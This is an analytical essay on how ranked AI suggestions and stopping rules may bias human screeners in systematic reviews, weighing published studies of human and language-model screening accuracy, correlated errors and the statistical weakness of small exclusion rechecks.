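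### How strict a screener should become

Some extra strictness is rational, because late records really are less likely to be relevant. Under the signal detection model used earlier, with a wrong exclusion counted as ten times as bad as a wrong inclusion, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ 10p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of relevant records in that part of the list and ln is the natural logarithm. For the earlier screener, whose d′ is 2.32, the formula gives these results.

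| Relevant records in this part of the list | Best threshold (c) | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.39 | 94% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.28 | 81% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 57% | 2% |

A screener who follows this rule perfectly still wrongly excludes 43% of the relevant records in the sparse part of the list. The rule is not irrational, because keeping a few more of these records would mean reading many more irrelevant papers. A review team that wants to find nearly everything in effect treats a wrong exclusion as far more than ten times as bad as a wrong inclusion, so it should want a lower threshold for inclusion throughout the list.

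If screeners miss more relevant records late in a ranking, that alone would not show automation bias. The late records may be harder to recognise, or the screeners may be responding sensibly to how rare relevant records are by that point. Screeners would be biased if they raised their threshold for inclusion by more than the ranking's accuracy justifies, for instance if they became just as strict late in a list that was secretly in random order.

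### How one doubtful exclusion can end the search

In ordinary screening, a wrong exclusion loses one record, but with active learning and a stopping rule it can lose several, because the screener's decisions train the model and count toward the rule.

Suppose a team stops screening after 50 irrelevant records in a row, and the next relevant records are the 30th and 70th in the queue. A screener who keeps the 30th restarts the count there, reaches the 70th and keeps it, and reads on to at least the 120th. A screener who doubts the 30th and drops it stops at the 50th and never sees the 70th, so the review loses two relevant records through one misjudgment.

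The loss can be larger once the model retrains. If the 30th record were the hackathon abstract from the AISysRev trial, keeping it would train the model to treat papers on education and events as potentially relevant to a review of time pressure. Dropping it would push similar papers further down the queue. A single label matters most at the start, when the model has few relevant examples.

The screener's strictness also affects when the rule takes effect. In a stretch where 1% of records are relevant, a screener using the threshold in the bottom row of the table has about a 34% chance of excluding the next 50 records in a row, compared with about 0.3% for a screener who still keeps 85% of relevant and 10% of irrelevant records. The difference would usually be smaller in practice, because real lists often end in records so plainly off topic that both screeners would exclude them. A long run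 of exclusions still partly reflects the screener's threshold, so a team that takes it as proof that no relevant records remain may be mistaken.

A tired screener's mistake can start this process without any deference to the ranking, but deference would strengthen it. A low position would encourage an exclusion, the exclusion would lower the position of similar records, and the growing run of exclusions would bring the end of screening closer. A wrong inclusion wastes time but doesn't cause relevant papers to be missed, because it restarts the count of consecutive exclusions and brings up more records like it.

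A live screener may decide differently about a record because of what came before it. Simulations cannot detect this influence because they replay labels from a finished review, so each record gets the same label wherever it appears. In one such simulation, Bergmann and colleagues used labels from an earlier event to calculate that screeners would have needed to read an average of 450 of 12,473 records to find all the relevant ones.

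### One reviewer and the same records again

Steijger (2026), in *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, compared ranked screening with an earlier manual screening of the same records. The records came from a published review of how AI could support the quality of life of people with dementia. Two people screened the first 10%, and Steijger then screened the rest alone, using Rayyan with its AI function off. Steijger later screened the records again in two separate ASReview projects.

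Set-up A ranked records by word frequencies and started with one relevant and three irrelevant examples. Set-up B used a neural network that represents the meaning of the text and started with two relevant and 45 irrelevant examples. In both, Steijger had to read at least 10% of the records and then continue until 50 in a row were irrelevant.

| | Manual | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records read | 4,690 | 830 | 798 |
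| Records kept | 283 | 78 | 87 |
| Kept both manually and in ASReview | – | 46 | 64 |
| Kept only in ASReview | – | 32 | 23 |
| Finally included studies among those kept | 30 | 16 | 21 |
| Average time per record | 15 seconds | 19 seconds | 25 seconds |

Two of the 21 studies that Steijger found with set-up B were among its starting examples, so the set-up found 19 of the other 28. Steijger concludes that the tested set-ups may not be enough for reviews that need nearly all the relevant evidence.

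This is an informative measure of the whole workflow, but it has a basic problem as evidence about decisions. The 237 of 283 manually kept records that set-up A missed include both records that Steijger never reached and records that Steijger read and rejected. If the software had shown 100 of the 283, Steijger would have rejected 54 of them and never reached 183. If it had shown 250, Steijger would have rejected 204 and never reached 33. A later stopping point might recover most of the missing records in the first case, but it would recover few in the second, because the reviewer had changed their mind about the rest. The same applies to the 219 missing records in set-up B.

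The published totals suggest which kind of miss was more common. Of the 283 records, 253 failed at the full-text stage. A random sample of 830 records would contain about 45 of these. Set-up A should have shown Steijger more than that, because it was designed to favour records that resemble relevant ones, yet Steijger kept only 30. In set-up B, Steijger kept 43, the number a random sample of that size would contain. By contrast, Steijger kept three to four times as many of the finally included studies as a random sample would have contained. Steijger therefore probably saw and rejected many of the 253. Alternatively, the model may have ranked them unusually low, perhaps because it had learned from early rejections of similar records.

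The ranking may not have caused these rejections. Steijger had probably already read most of the 283 papers in full, since the original review divided the work the same way at the full-text stage. Remembering which papers had failed would produce this pattern. About 11% of the records kept manually reached the final review, compared with 21% in set-up A and 24% in set-up B.

Memory should also have made the finally included studies easy to recognise. If so, Steijger probably never reached most of the 14 studies missing from set-up A and the 9 missing from set-up B. The ranking and stopping rule may therefore explain most of the lost studies, while the reviewer's changed decisions may explain many of the other differences.

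Steijger's standards may also have changed for reasons other than memory. Steijger kept 32 records in set-up A and 23 in set-up B that the manual screening had excluded. Some may have been relevant, but they could not be counted as ASReview's finds because nobody had read the full papers for the original review. The longer time per record suggests that Steijger did not rush through the ranked records. Records near the top are more plausible and probably take longer to judge, although the times also come from two different programs.

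Steijger has publicly released the manual decisions and the decisions from both ASReview projects, so anyone can check whether each missing record has a label from ASReview. This would show how many of the missing records were rejected and how many were never read, but not why records were rejected.

If the files also preserve the order of screening, they would allow a more direct test. The two set-ups ranked the records differently, so some records must have come early in one and late in the other. If Steijger tended to keep these records when they came early and reject them when they came late, regardless of which set-up was used first, memory or a gradual change in standards would not easily explain the pattern. With one reviewer and perhaps few such records, the evidence would still be only suggestive.

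Van der Pol and colleagues (2024) also compared AI-assisted and manual selection of abstracts, in real time for a rheumatology review, and Gauthier Mongeon and colleagues (2026) compared ASReview with manual screening in a rapid review in the social sciences. Screening in real time can avoid the problem of screeners remembering the final list, provided different people do the manual and the ranked screening. But readers can learn little from the recall figure in any such comparison about how order influences decisions unless the team also records which of the missed abstracts the screener saw.

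### What a recheck of exclusions can find

In Screenathon 2.0, the European event described earlier, screeners used ASReview to screen about 15% of some 45,000 records on 11 disease topics. Everyone working on a topic trained the same model, so one person's mistake could change the order in which colleagues saw records. Each person screened between 3 and 2,496 records. Bergmann and colleagues give the stopping rule as 50 consecutive irrelevant records in one passage and 20 in others. Only six topics had met the rule of 20 by the end of the third day.

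To find missing publications, the organisers then screened another 511 records, which added 11 publications to the review. They also rechecked excluded records with a procedure called a noisy-label filter, which recovered the 17 publications mentioned at the start. Someone had seen and rejected each of these 17, unlike the misses in the dementia comparison.

The filter therefore shows that screeners made mistakes, but not why. No group screened the same records in random order, so the number of wrong exclusions without a ranking is unknown. People also make such mistakes without AI, as the randomised trial of single reviewers showed.

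Most of the 17 came from one topic, which suggests a local cause. Thirteen concerned heart failure, where they made up almost a third of the 42 final inclusions. Two concerned multiple sclerosis, one breast cancer and one coronary artery disease. If ranking influenced screeners in general, the 17 should have been spread more evenly, because all 11 topics used the same kind of ranking. A misunderstanding of the criteria in one team, or one prolific screener with a strict threshold, would explain the concentration better. Bergmann and colleagues suspect that a shortened training session left new screeners less prepared and lowered label quality.

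The filter is also poorly suited to finding mistakes caused by deference. A recheck that stops after 20 irrelevant records is useful only if the most likely candidates come first, so it mainly finds records that the screener excluded but the final model scores as probably relevant. Some of the 17 may even have been near the top of the queue when the screener rejected them, in which case the screener ignored a correct suggestion to include them. The model may have scored others low at first and higher after more training, so the screener's view at the time can't be inferred from the final scores.

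If a screener excluded a relevant record because it came late in the list, the model would probably still give it a low score, especially after being trained on that exclusion. The recheck might then stop before reaching that record. A random sample of exclusions would include such records in proportion to their number, but at a prevalence of a few tenths of a per cent, the sample would have to be large to find many.

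Rechecking exclusions can also influence decisions. In a study by Sakai and colleagues, topic writers looked again at pages that they had marked as irrelevant but hired assessors had marked as relevant, and decided that almost half were relevant after all. This suggests that even people who define the question make many wrong exclusions, but the writers knew that others had judged these pages relevant, which could have swayed them. People who recheck the exclusions at the top of a filter's list are in a similar position and may defer to the filter, although full-text reading should catch any wrong inclusions that result.

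## How accurate the suggestions are, and when following them helps

When a screener and the AI disagree, whether following the AI helps the review depends on which of them is wrong more often, and on whether the mistakes wrongly exclude studies or wrongly include them.

### How often people miss relevant records

The best measurement of human accuracy comes from the randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. Its 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Screeners working alone kept 86.6% of the relevant records and dropped 79.2% of the irrelevant ones, while pairs kept 97.5% and dropped 68.7%. The participants were trained volunteers on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform, so people who wrote the screening criteria may do better.

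If two volunteers' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss a relevant record 1.8% of the time (13.4% of 13.4%). The pairs in the trial missed 2.5% of relevant records, so a second volunteer would catch about four in five of those that the first one missed.

*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) found that single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from 0% to 58%. The difficulty of the criteria probably explains part of this variation. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers wrongly rejected 4 of 109 included studies. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review whose definition of a participant was more complicated, volunteers missed 14 of 123.

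*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews from one American centre and found that 10.76% of individual abstract decisions disagreed with the final list of included studies. This figure is easy to misuse, because at least 74% of these errors were inclusions that the team reversed after reading the full paper, and many of those were probably sensible caution. A record went on to full text if either reviewer wanted it, so at most one of the two reviewers can have wrongly excluded any study on the final list. Since 5.48% of records reached that list, wrong exclusions can account for at most 2.74% of decisions. The figure also omits relevant records that both reviewers excluded.

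A few missed studies may or may not affect a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites two earlier investigations of single screening. One found no change in conclusions, and the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

### What models from 2022 to 2024 got wrong

Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) summarise the early tests of language models in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*. In the underlying results, the models wrongly excluded a median of 10% of the relevant records and wrongly included a median of 28% of the irrelevant ones. The abstract labels the 10% "incorrect inclusion decisions" and the 28% "incorrect exclusion decisions", which could lead readers to think the models wrongly excluded relevant records almost three times as often as they did.

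These results come from models of the GPT-3 to GPT-4 generations, and nearly all the results compare the model with the consensus of expert reviewers. Because that consensus defines the right answer, the experts have an error rate of zero and no model could beat them. One study also tested non-experts, on 1,198 records. The non-experts missed 38% of the relevant records, whereas ChatGPT missed 5%. ChatGPT also kept 35% of the irrelevant records, compared with 2% for the non-experts. It found more relevant records because it kept far more records of both kinds, but the non-experts were slightly better at telling relevant records from irrelevant ones (a d′ of 2.4 against 2.0).

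Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. Three researchers and six models screened the same 800 records from 23 Cochrane reviews. The researchers had not written the reviews, and the published lists of included studies served as the answer key. The highest sensitivity was 1.000 among the models and 0.775 among the researchers, but the model with perfect sensitivity also kept most of the irrelevant records.

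| Screener | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records dropped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three researchers | 77.5% | 95.5% | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 39.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 89.6% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0% | 94.3% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9% | 96.6% | 2.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than all three researchers on both measures. Its sensitivity was about four percentage points higher than the best researcher's, but with 271 relevant records, that difference could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because Sanghera and colleagues tried several prompts for each model and reported the most successful one.

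They then ran five of the models on all 119,695 records from the 23 searches. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the smaller set already contained all 271 relevant records, so this doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. The larger run adds a realistic prevalence of relevant records, 0.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested excluding about 117,000 records and was wrong about 48 of them, or one in 2,400. Those 48 were 18% of the relevant records. A screener could check hundreds of its exclusion suggestions without finding a mistake and conclude that checking was pointless.

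### Tests of newer models

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, asked the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Thinking to rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews. The model placed 72% of the 1,123 included publications in the top 15% of its rankings. But the lowest-ranked main report of an included study came below 89% of the abstracts, and the lowest-ranked supplementary publication came below 96%.

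They also tested ASReview on ten of the reviews, labelling each record according to the published review. When they stopped at 500 records per review, they had found 373 of 419 included publications (89%), a good result for at most 6% of the reading. The test does not show how much further a team would have had to read to find the other 46. Like other simulations that replay published labels, it also leaves out the screener's mistakes.

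Two tests from late 2026 produced very different results. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on three topics in materials science, with between 200 and 440 labelled records per topic. The best model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was between 0.96 and 0.98. The published scores imply that GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 2% of relevant records on one topic, 6% on another and 12% on the third. The 12% could be a single missed paper, since finding seven of eight relevant papers would produce the same scores.

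Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,726 records from 24 published reviews. Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. The new models averaged 0.365, only slightly above the 0.347 average of seven older models. As a rough comparison, the average volunteer in the randomised trial would score 0.47 if 12% of the records were relevant, as in the full set that Huotala and colleagues sampled from.

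The source of the correct answers may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues had experts label the records using the same written criteria that they gave the models. Huotala and colleagues took their labels from published reviews, whose authors may have applied unwritten understandings or criteria that nobody can judge from an abstract. Recall improved slightly when Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of seven reviews more clearly. Both teams ran most models at low reasoning settings, so higher settings might improve the results, although Huotala and colleagues had found little benefit from extra reasoning in earlier work.

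A late-2026 model may therefore screen abstracts more accurately than a single human screener when the topic is clearly defined, but the evidence suggests it is less accurate when the criteria are vague.

### Following a better judge in only one direction

When the AI is more accurate than the screener, ignoring its suggestions means the review misses relevant studies. In the test by Sanghera and colleagues, the best researcher kept 210 of the 271 relevant records and 24 irrelevant ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 222 relevant records and 18 irrelevant ones. If this researcher had adopted all of the model's decisions, the review would have gained 12 relevant records and had 6 fewer irrelevant papers to read in full.

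This gain depends on following both kinds of suggestion, because following an exclusion suggestion can never add a relevant record. The table shows what would happen if the researcher followed only one kind, assuming the researcher's mistakes and the model's were unrelated.

| Suggestions the researcher follows | Relevant kept (of 271) | Irrelevant kept (of 529) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 24 |
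| All | 222 | 18 |
| Only exclusion suggestions | 172 | 1 |
| Only inclusion suggestions | 260 | 41 |

A researcher who followed the AI only when it suggested exclusion would lose 38 relevant records. Following exclusions more readily than inclusions could therefore harm a review even when the AI is better than the screener on both measures. In a real search, with far more irrelevant records, the researcher would avoid reading many more full texts but would still lose the same 38 studies.

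Assuming that the researcher's and the model's mistakes are unrelated exaggerates these differences. If the researcher had already missed every relevant record that the model missed, following its exclusions would lose no relevant records and following its inclusions would add only 12. The real figures lie between these extremes.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

Overlapping mistakes make deference less harmful, because the screener would have made the same mistake anyway. But they also make human checking less useful. Suppose that a person misses a share h of relevant records, an AI misses a share m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

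hm + ρ√[h(1 − h)m(1 − m)]

If a person misses 13% of relevant records (h) and an AI misses 10% (m), both would miss the same 1.3% of records if their mistakes were unrelated, and the same 5.3% if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.4. The person would catch 87% of the AI's wrong exclusions in the first case and fewer than half in the second.

A correlation of 0.4 between two language models' misses is realistic. Of the 271 relevant records in the Cochrane test, GPT-4o missed 26 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 48. If these misses had been unrelated, the models would have shared about 5. Their combined results show that they shared 17, a correlation of 0.41. Adding Claude as a second screener would therefore have caught only 9 of GPT-4o's 26 misses. For pairs of volunteers in the randomised trial, the correlation is about 0.06.

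Huotala and colleagues cite the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided each is right more than half the time. Language models share much of their training data, so they are probably not independent. Huotala and colleagues compared the decisions of nine models and found close agreement (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but warn that this could mean either that the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. A screener who sees "exclude" from three models therefore has much less than three times the evidence that one model would give.

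There is less evidence on how much people's mistakes overlap with an AI's. Sanghera and colleagues found that reviews on which people had low sensitivity tended to be difficult for the models too, but the relationship was weak, explaining about 20% of the variation. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a test of an AI platform on 160 abstracts, allows a comparison of individual records. The AI made errors on 6 of the 22 abstracts on which human reviewers had disagreed with each other (27%), and on 23 of the other 138 (17%). This suggests some overlap, but the numbers are small.

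An AI model is likely to miss some of the same unusual studies that human screeners miss. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a review in which pairs of screeners wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. A model reading the same abstracts would have no more information. The review team recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of included studies, which provided information the abstracts lacked. One of the four studies that volunteers missed in the COVID-19 reviews was a small modelling study from before the pandemic, which an AI model might also fail to connect with the review question.

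When the person defers to the AI, their mistakes overlap more. Suppose the person whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's now sees its suggestions and gives way on 30% of the relevant records that it wrongly suggests excluding. The share of relevant records that both reject rises from 1.3% to 3.9%. Every record would still get a human and an AI decision, but the person would catch fewer of the AI's wrong exclusions than you would expect from the individual accuracy figures.

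### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers score an AI against labels that are also human decisions. In *ReviewGenie*, reviewers rechecked 24 abstracts that people had included and the AI had excluded. Without knowing the earlier decisions, they agreed with the AI on all 24. Some exclusions recorded as AI errors may therefore be correct, although screeners are often supposed to keep doubtful abstracts.

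Wrong labels can also make an AI look more accurate than it is. If both original reviewers wrongly excluded a study, it is labeled irrelevant, so a model that also excludes it is scored as correct, while a model that includes it is scored as making a false inclusion. Errors that people and models share are the hardest to see in an accuracy test, and human checking is also least likely to catch them.

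Published reviews may also appear in a model's training data. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this by using four reviews published after its models' training had ended. Across 515 prompts, three older open models kept 84% of relevant records on average but dropped only 37% of irrelevant ones. These models were weaker than those in the late-2026 tests, so their modest result is little evidence of how much training data inflates other scores.

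### Why an average cannot settle one review

An AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate it will be on a particular team's records. Huotala and colleagues found bigger differences between reviews than between models, as did *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a survey of AI in health economics. The ranking of models can also change from one review to another. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran 12 models on two software engineering reviews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked ninth on one, with 70% of its decisions correct, and second on the other, with 83%. Llama 4 Scout fell from third to ninth.

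Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, compared the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with that of a single human reviewer, using the human figures from the randomised trial. Averaged over six reviews, the model matched the human sensitivity but had lower specificity. It reached both human figures on a review of treatments for attention deficit disorder, but neither on a review of calcium channel blockers, a group of blood pressure drugs. The share of relevant records did not explain which reviews were difficult, so a team could not have predicted the result from its search.

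How a team sets up the model also affects its suggestions. Sanghera and colleagues could make the same model more or less inclusive by changing the prompt. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5's automatic mode excluded every article, while its agent mode included studies only weakly related to the question. A screener who had learned to distrust the automatic mode's exclusions would be poorly prepared for the agent mode's mistaken inclusions.

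A team can test the AI on a sample of its own records, but relevant ones are scarce. To be 95% confident that the AI misses no more than 13% of them, the share that a single volunteer misses, the team would need it to classify 22 relevant records without a mistake. At a prevalence of 3%, that means screening about 730 records by hand. Showing that it misses no more than 5% would take 59 relevant records and almost 2,000 decisions, which is most of the work in a typical review. Many reviews do not have that many relevant records. Of the 23 Cochrane reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used, the largest had 31 and nine had five or fewer.

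Even a correct estimate of an AI's average accuracy doesn't reliably predict its results in a small review. An AI that finds 90% of relevant records on average has a 41% chance of missing at least one in a review that should include five. If it misses the largest trial on the question, the other four may not be enough to support the same conclusion.

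## What published reviews and surveys of screeners show

Review teams have used AI cues for years, but most of their methods sections leave out what the screeners saw. In *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025) examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024 in three leading outlets for health, social and environmental research. Only 121 explicitly reported using machine learning, nearly always for screening. Another 318 named screening software with optional machine-learning features, but only 33 of those reported using them.

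Some of the other teams probably finished screening before the features existed. But Covidence has ranked records by predicted relevance by default since 2022, so a team could have screened in ranked order without choosing to, or without knowing it.

Abogunrin, Liu and Higuchi Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, looked only at health reviews that reported using AI. They found 111, of which 24 used ASReview and 18 used Rayyan's machine learning. Some review teams worried that a record's position might influence the decision to include it ("rank-order bias"), but this was a concern, not a measured effect. Abogunrin and colleagues screened 11,872 records in Rayyan but do not report whether they had computed its ratings.

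Reviewers who screen "independently" of each other may still see records in an order set by AI. Two reviewers screened independently for *Psychopathology in female offenders of terrorism and violent extremism*, a 2023 review, but ASReview had put the records most likely to be relevant first for both of them. A protocol for a review of dementia care, *Methodologies and methods for the development, evaluation and implementation of psychosocial interventions*, gives three reasons for choosing Covidence: it allows "independent, blinded screening", ranks records by how likely the team is to include them, and lets the team create its own exclusion labels. This blinding hides colleagues' decisions, but reviewers can still see the ranking.

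Some teams also assign more screeners to the records that the software ranks highly. In 19 of the reviews that Scotti and colleagues examined, people read every record and machine learning only set the order. Twelve of these teams had two people screen the high-ranked records and one person screen the rest. If their screeners were as accurate as the volunteers in the randomised trial of single screening, they would miss 2.5% of the relevant records near the top of the list and 13.4% of those further down, even if nobody deferred to the ranking.

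### Sixty-six clean checks

Martiadis, Scognamiglio and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude the eligibility criteria for their review, *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*. For each of 687 records, the model proposed including it, retrieving the full text or excluding it, and gave a one-line reason. Both reviewers examined the 24 records that the model proposed including or retrieving. The team also rescreened a random sample of 66 of the 663 proposed exclusions, and the result matched the model's proposal in all 66 cases. The report is fairly detailed, but it leaves open whether the model's proposals swayed the reviewers' decisions.

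The article states that two independent reviewers screened all 687 records, but it describes human checks of only 90, so it is unclear who read the other 597. If two people had already screened everything, rechecking 66 would have added little. If the reviewers read the 597 with the model's verdict and reason in view, deference could have affected their decisions. If no one read them, the model excluded those records alone, and there was no human decision for it to influence.

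The team retrieved 24 full texts, exactly as many as the model had favoured. This match does not show whether the model swayed the reviewers, because it could have occurred if the model was accurate, if the reviewers deferred to it, or if they never saw the other records.

The clean sample is weaker evidence than it sounds. If *k* of the 663 exclusions were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 66 would contain none of them is

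P = (597 ÷ 663) × (596 ÷ 662) × (595 ÷ 661) × …

with *k* factors in all. With 10 wrong exclusions, the sample would still be clean 35% of the time. With 27, it would be clean 5.5% of the time, and with 28, just under 5%. At the conventional 5% level, zero errors in 66 is therefore compatible with anything from no wrong exclusions to 27.

If the model had missed 27 records worth retrieving, that would be more than it favoured in total. It would have found only 24 of 51 such records, a sensitivity of 47%. Nine of the 24 full texts qualified for the review, and at the same rate the 27 missed records would contain about ten more eligible studies.

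That is the upper limit, and the true figure is probably much lower. A more realistic guess uses the test by Sanghera and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 18% of relevant records. At that rate, the 663 exclusions would include about five mistakes, and a sample of 66 would include none of them 59% of the time. The team would have had to recheck about 300 records for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

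### Whether the recheckers knew the answer

All of these figures hold only if the person rechecking recognises every wrong exclusion in the sample. Martiadis and colleagues describe the recheck as independent but do not report whether the recheckers could see the model's proposals. Hiding the proposals would not have blinded recheckers who knew where the sample came from, because the model had proposed excluding every record in it. To conceal that, the team would have had to mix in some records that the model had proposed including.

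A rechecker who worked without any cue and caught 86.6% of relevant records, like the average volunteer in the randomised trial, would raise the limit from 27 wrong exclusions to 32. If the rechecker instead saw the model's proposals and accepted half of the mistakes they would otherwise have caught, the limit would be about 66. A rechecker who always accepted the model's proposal would agree with it 66 times out of 66, however many mistakes it had made.

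Perfect agreement is a little surprising if the recheck was blind, because people working alone usually keep some irrelevant records. The best researcher in Sanghera and colleagues' test excluded 95.5% of the irrelevant records, and someone with that rate would exclude 66 in a row only about 5% of the time. But the rechecked abstracts may have been unusually easy. More than half of the 687 records came from following citations to and from the included studies, which probably brought in many plainly off-topic papers.

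The workflow also handles the model's wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions differently. Two people checked every record the model suggested including, and full-text review then removed 15 of the 24. If the sample was the only check on exclusions, a wrong exclusion had a 10% chance of being seen by a person. The review would then accept nearly all exclusion suggestions but scrutinise every inclusion suggestion, making the results asymmetric even if people responded to both kinds of suggestion in the same way.

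Citation searching can recover wrongly excluded publications, as it did in the review described by Affengruber and colleagues, but it may not have helped in the review by Martiadis and colleagues. There, the search found 48 records that the team had already identified, and the team set them aside as duplicates. A study that the language model had wrongly excluded would apparently not have been reconsidered. Martiadis and colleagues list the unregistered protocol and several unsearched databases among the review's limitations, but not the use of the model.

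### Screening first and comparing afterwards

*The Evolution of Data-Driven Management Zone Delineation* (Heidari, Khanmohammadi and Samavati, 2026) reviews methods for dividing farm fields into zones that need different amounts of water, seed or fertiliser. The lead author screened 300 titles and abstracts before three language models judged the same records. Each model returned a decision to include or exclude, a confidence score and a short reason.

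| Model | Records judged | Agreement with the author | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 300 | 81.0% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 298 | 65.8% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 113 | 75.2% | 0.53 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemini classified few records because its content-safety filter blocked the rest.

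These agreement rates are lower than the perfect agreement in the antipsychotics review but much more informative, because the author decided before seeing any verdict, so deference cannot have inflated them. The two sets of records were also very different. The author kept about half of the 300, while all 66 antipsychotics abstracts were proposed exclusions, on which agreement is easier to reach.

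The author then rechecked every record on which a model had disagreed with the original decision, knowing that it had, and could still have deferred to the model at this step. The published rates imply that there were at least 128 such records among the 300. Llama and DeepSeek gave the same verdict on 201 records, and on 31 of those they both contradicted the author. They contradicted each other on another 97, so one of them must have contradicted the author on each.

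Heidari and colleagues report the agreement rates but not how many decisions changed on the second look. They published the human decisions, the models' outputs and notes on how each disagreement ended. If the files include the author's first decisions, anyone could calculate separate switch rates for suggestions to include and suggestions to exclude. Those rates would probably overstate deference, since people also change their minds when they reread a difficult abstract without advice. Correcting for that would have required the author to reread some records where the models agreed with the first decision, which was also the only way to find mistakes they shared.

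Screening first protected the author's judgement only on the 300 records that an automatic keyword score had selected from 1,038. The score added points for terms such as "cluster" and "yield map" and subtracted them for terms such as "policy". Heidari and colleagues describe it as a way to prioritise records, not to exclude them, but they had fixed the number to screen at 300, so the other 738 were excluded unread. Since the author sent 154 of the top 300 to full text, the records just below the cut-off probably included relevant ones too. Some of them may have missed the cut only because the final tie-breaker was alphabetical order by title.

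### What screeners say about the tools

Surveys of screeners have mostly asked whether they trust AI or would use it. At Screenathon 2.0, 13 of the 27 screeners rated their trust in AI-aided reviewing on a scale from 0 to 100. Bergmann and colleagues report average ratings of 67.7 for before the event and 78.5 for after it. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 5 to 16 points for the increase.

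The participants gave both trust ratings on the last day, so the "before" rating relies on memory. People who have just enjoyed an event may remember having been more sceptical than they were. There was also no comparison group that screened without AI. When the participants reported that their trust had risen, the organisers had not yet finished checking for wrong exclusions, which took about six weeks, so nobody could tell them how many relevant publications they had missed.

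Respondents also showed no clear preference, despite the rise in trust. Seven of 13 chose AI-aided screening as their favourite way of working. But of the eight who had also attended the first Screenathon, where people screened every record, four preferred that event and two the new one.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. *The introduction and adoption of artificial intelligence in systematic literature reviews*, published in October 2025, applied this method to screening tools with 187 participants, more than half of whom were unfamiliar with AI. The hypothetical tools differed in their role in screening, the skill they required, their sensitivity, the work they saved and the investment needed to train them. Participants were more likely to choose tools that saved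 more work and tools that needed only intermediate skill. The paper concludes that reviewers want sensitive tools that assist people rather than replace them.

Abogunrin, Slob and colleagues, in *Preferences of Artificial Intelligence Use in Systematic Literature Reviews*, report preliminary results from 173 participants suggesting that sensitivity mattered most in the choice of an AI tool. The coefficients were 5.3 for sensitivity and 1.3 for workload reduction. If both measures were scaled from 0 to 1, a 10-percentage-point increase in sensitivity would multiply the odds of choosing a tool by 1.7, and the same increase in workload reduction would multiply them by 1.14.

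These preferences make deference more important to study, though they do not measure it. People who use a tool as an assistant make the decisions themselves but see its suggestions, so they can defer to them. A highly sensitive tool also wrongly excludes few studies, so a screener who chose it for its sensitivity has a reason to accept its exclusion suggestions without much checking.

Other surveys ask about accuracy or ease of use. In *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, Flemyng (2025) asked 92 people what share of relevant records AI-assisted screening should find (its recall). The reported answers ranged from 85% to 92.5%, depending on the type of review and the confidence in the result, although some respondents were unsure what recall meant. For *Performance and usability of machine learning for screening in systematic reviews* (2019), 11 research staff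 were invited to try three tools and complete a survey. The exercise involved screening a training set and then downloading the predictions, so the predictions had little opportunity to influence screening decisions.

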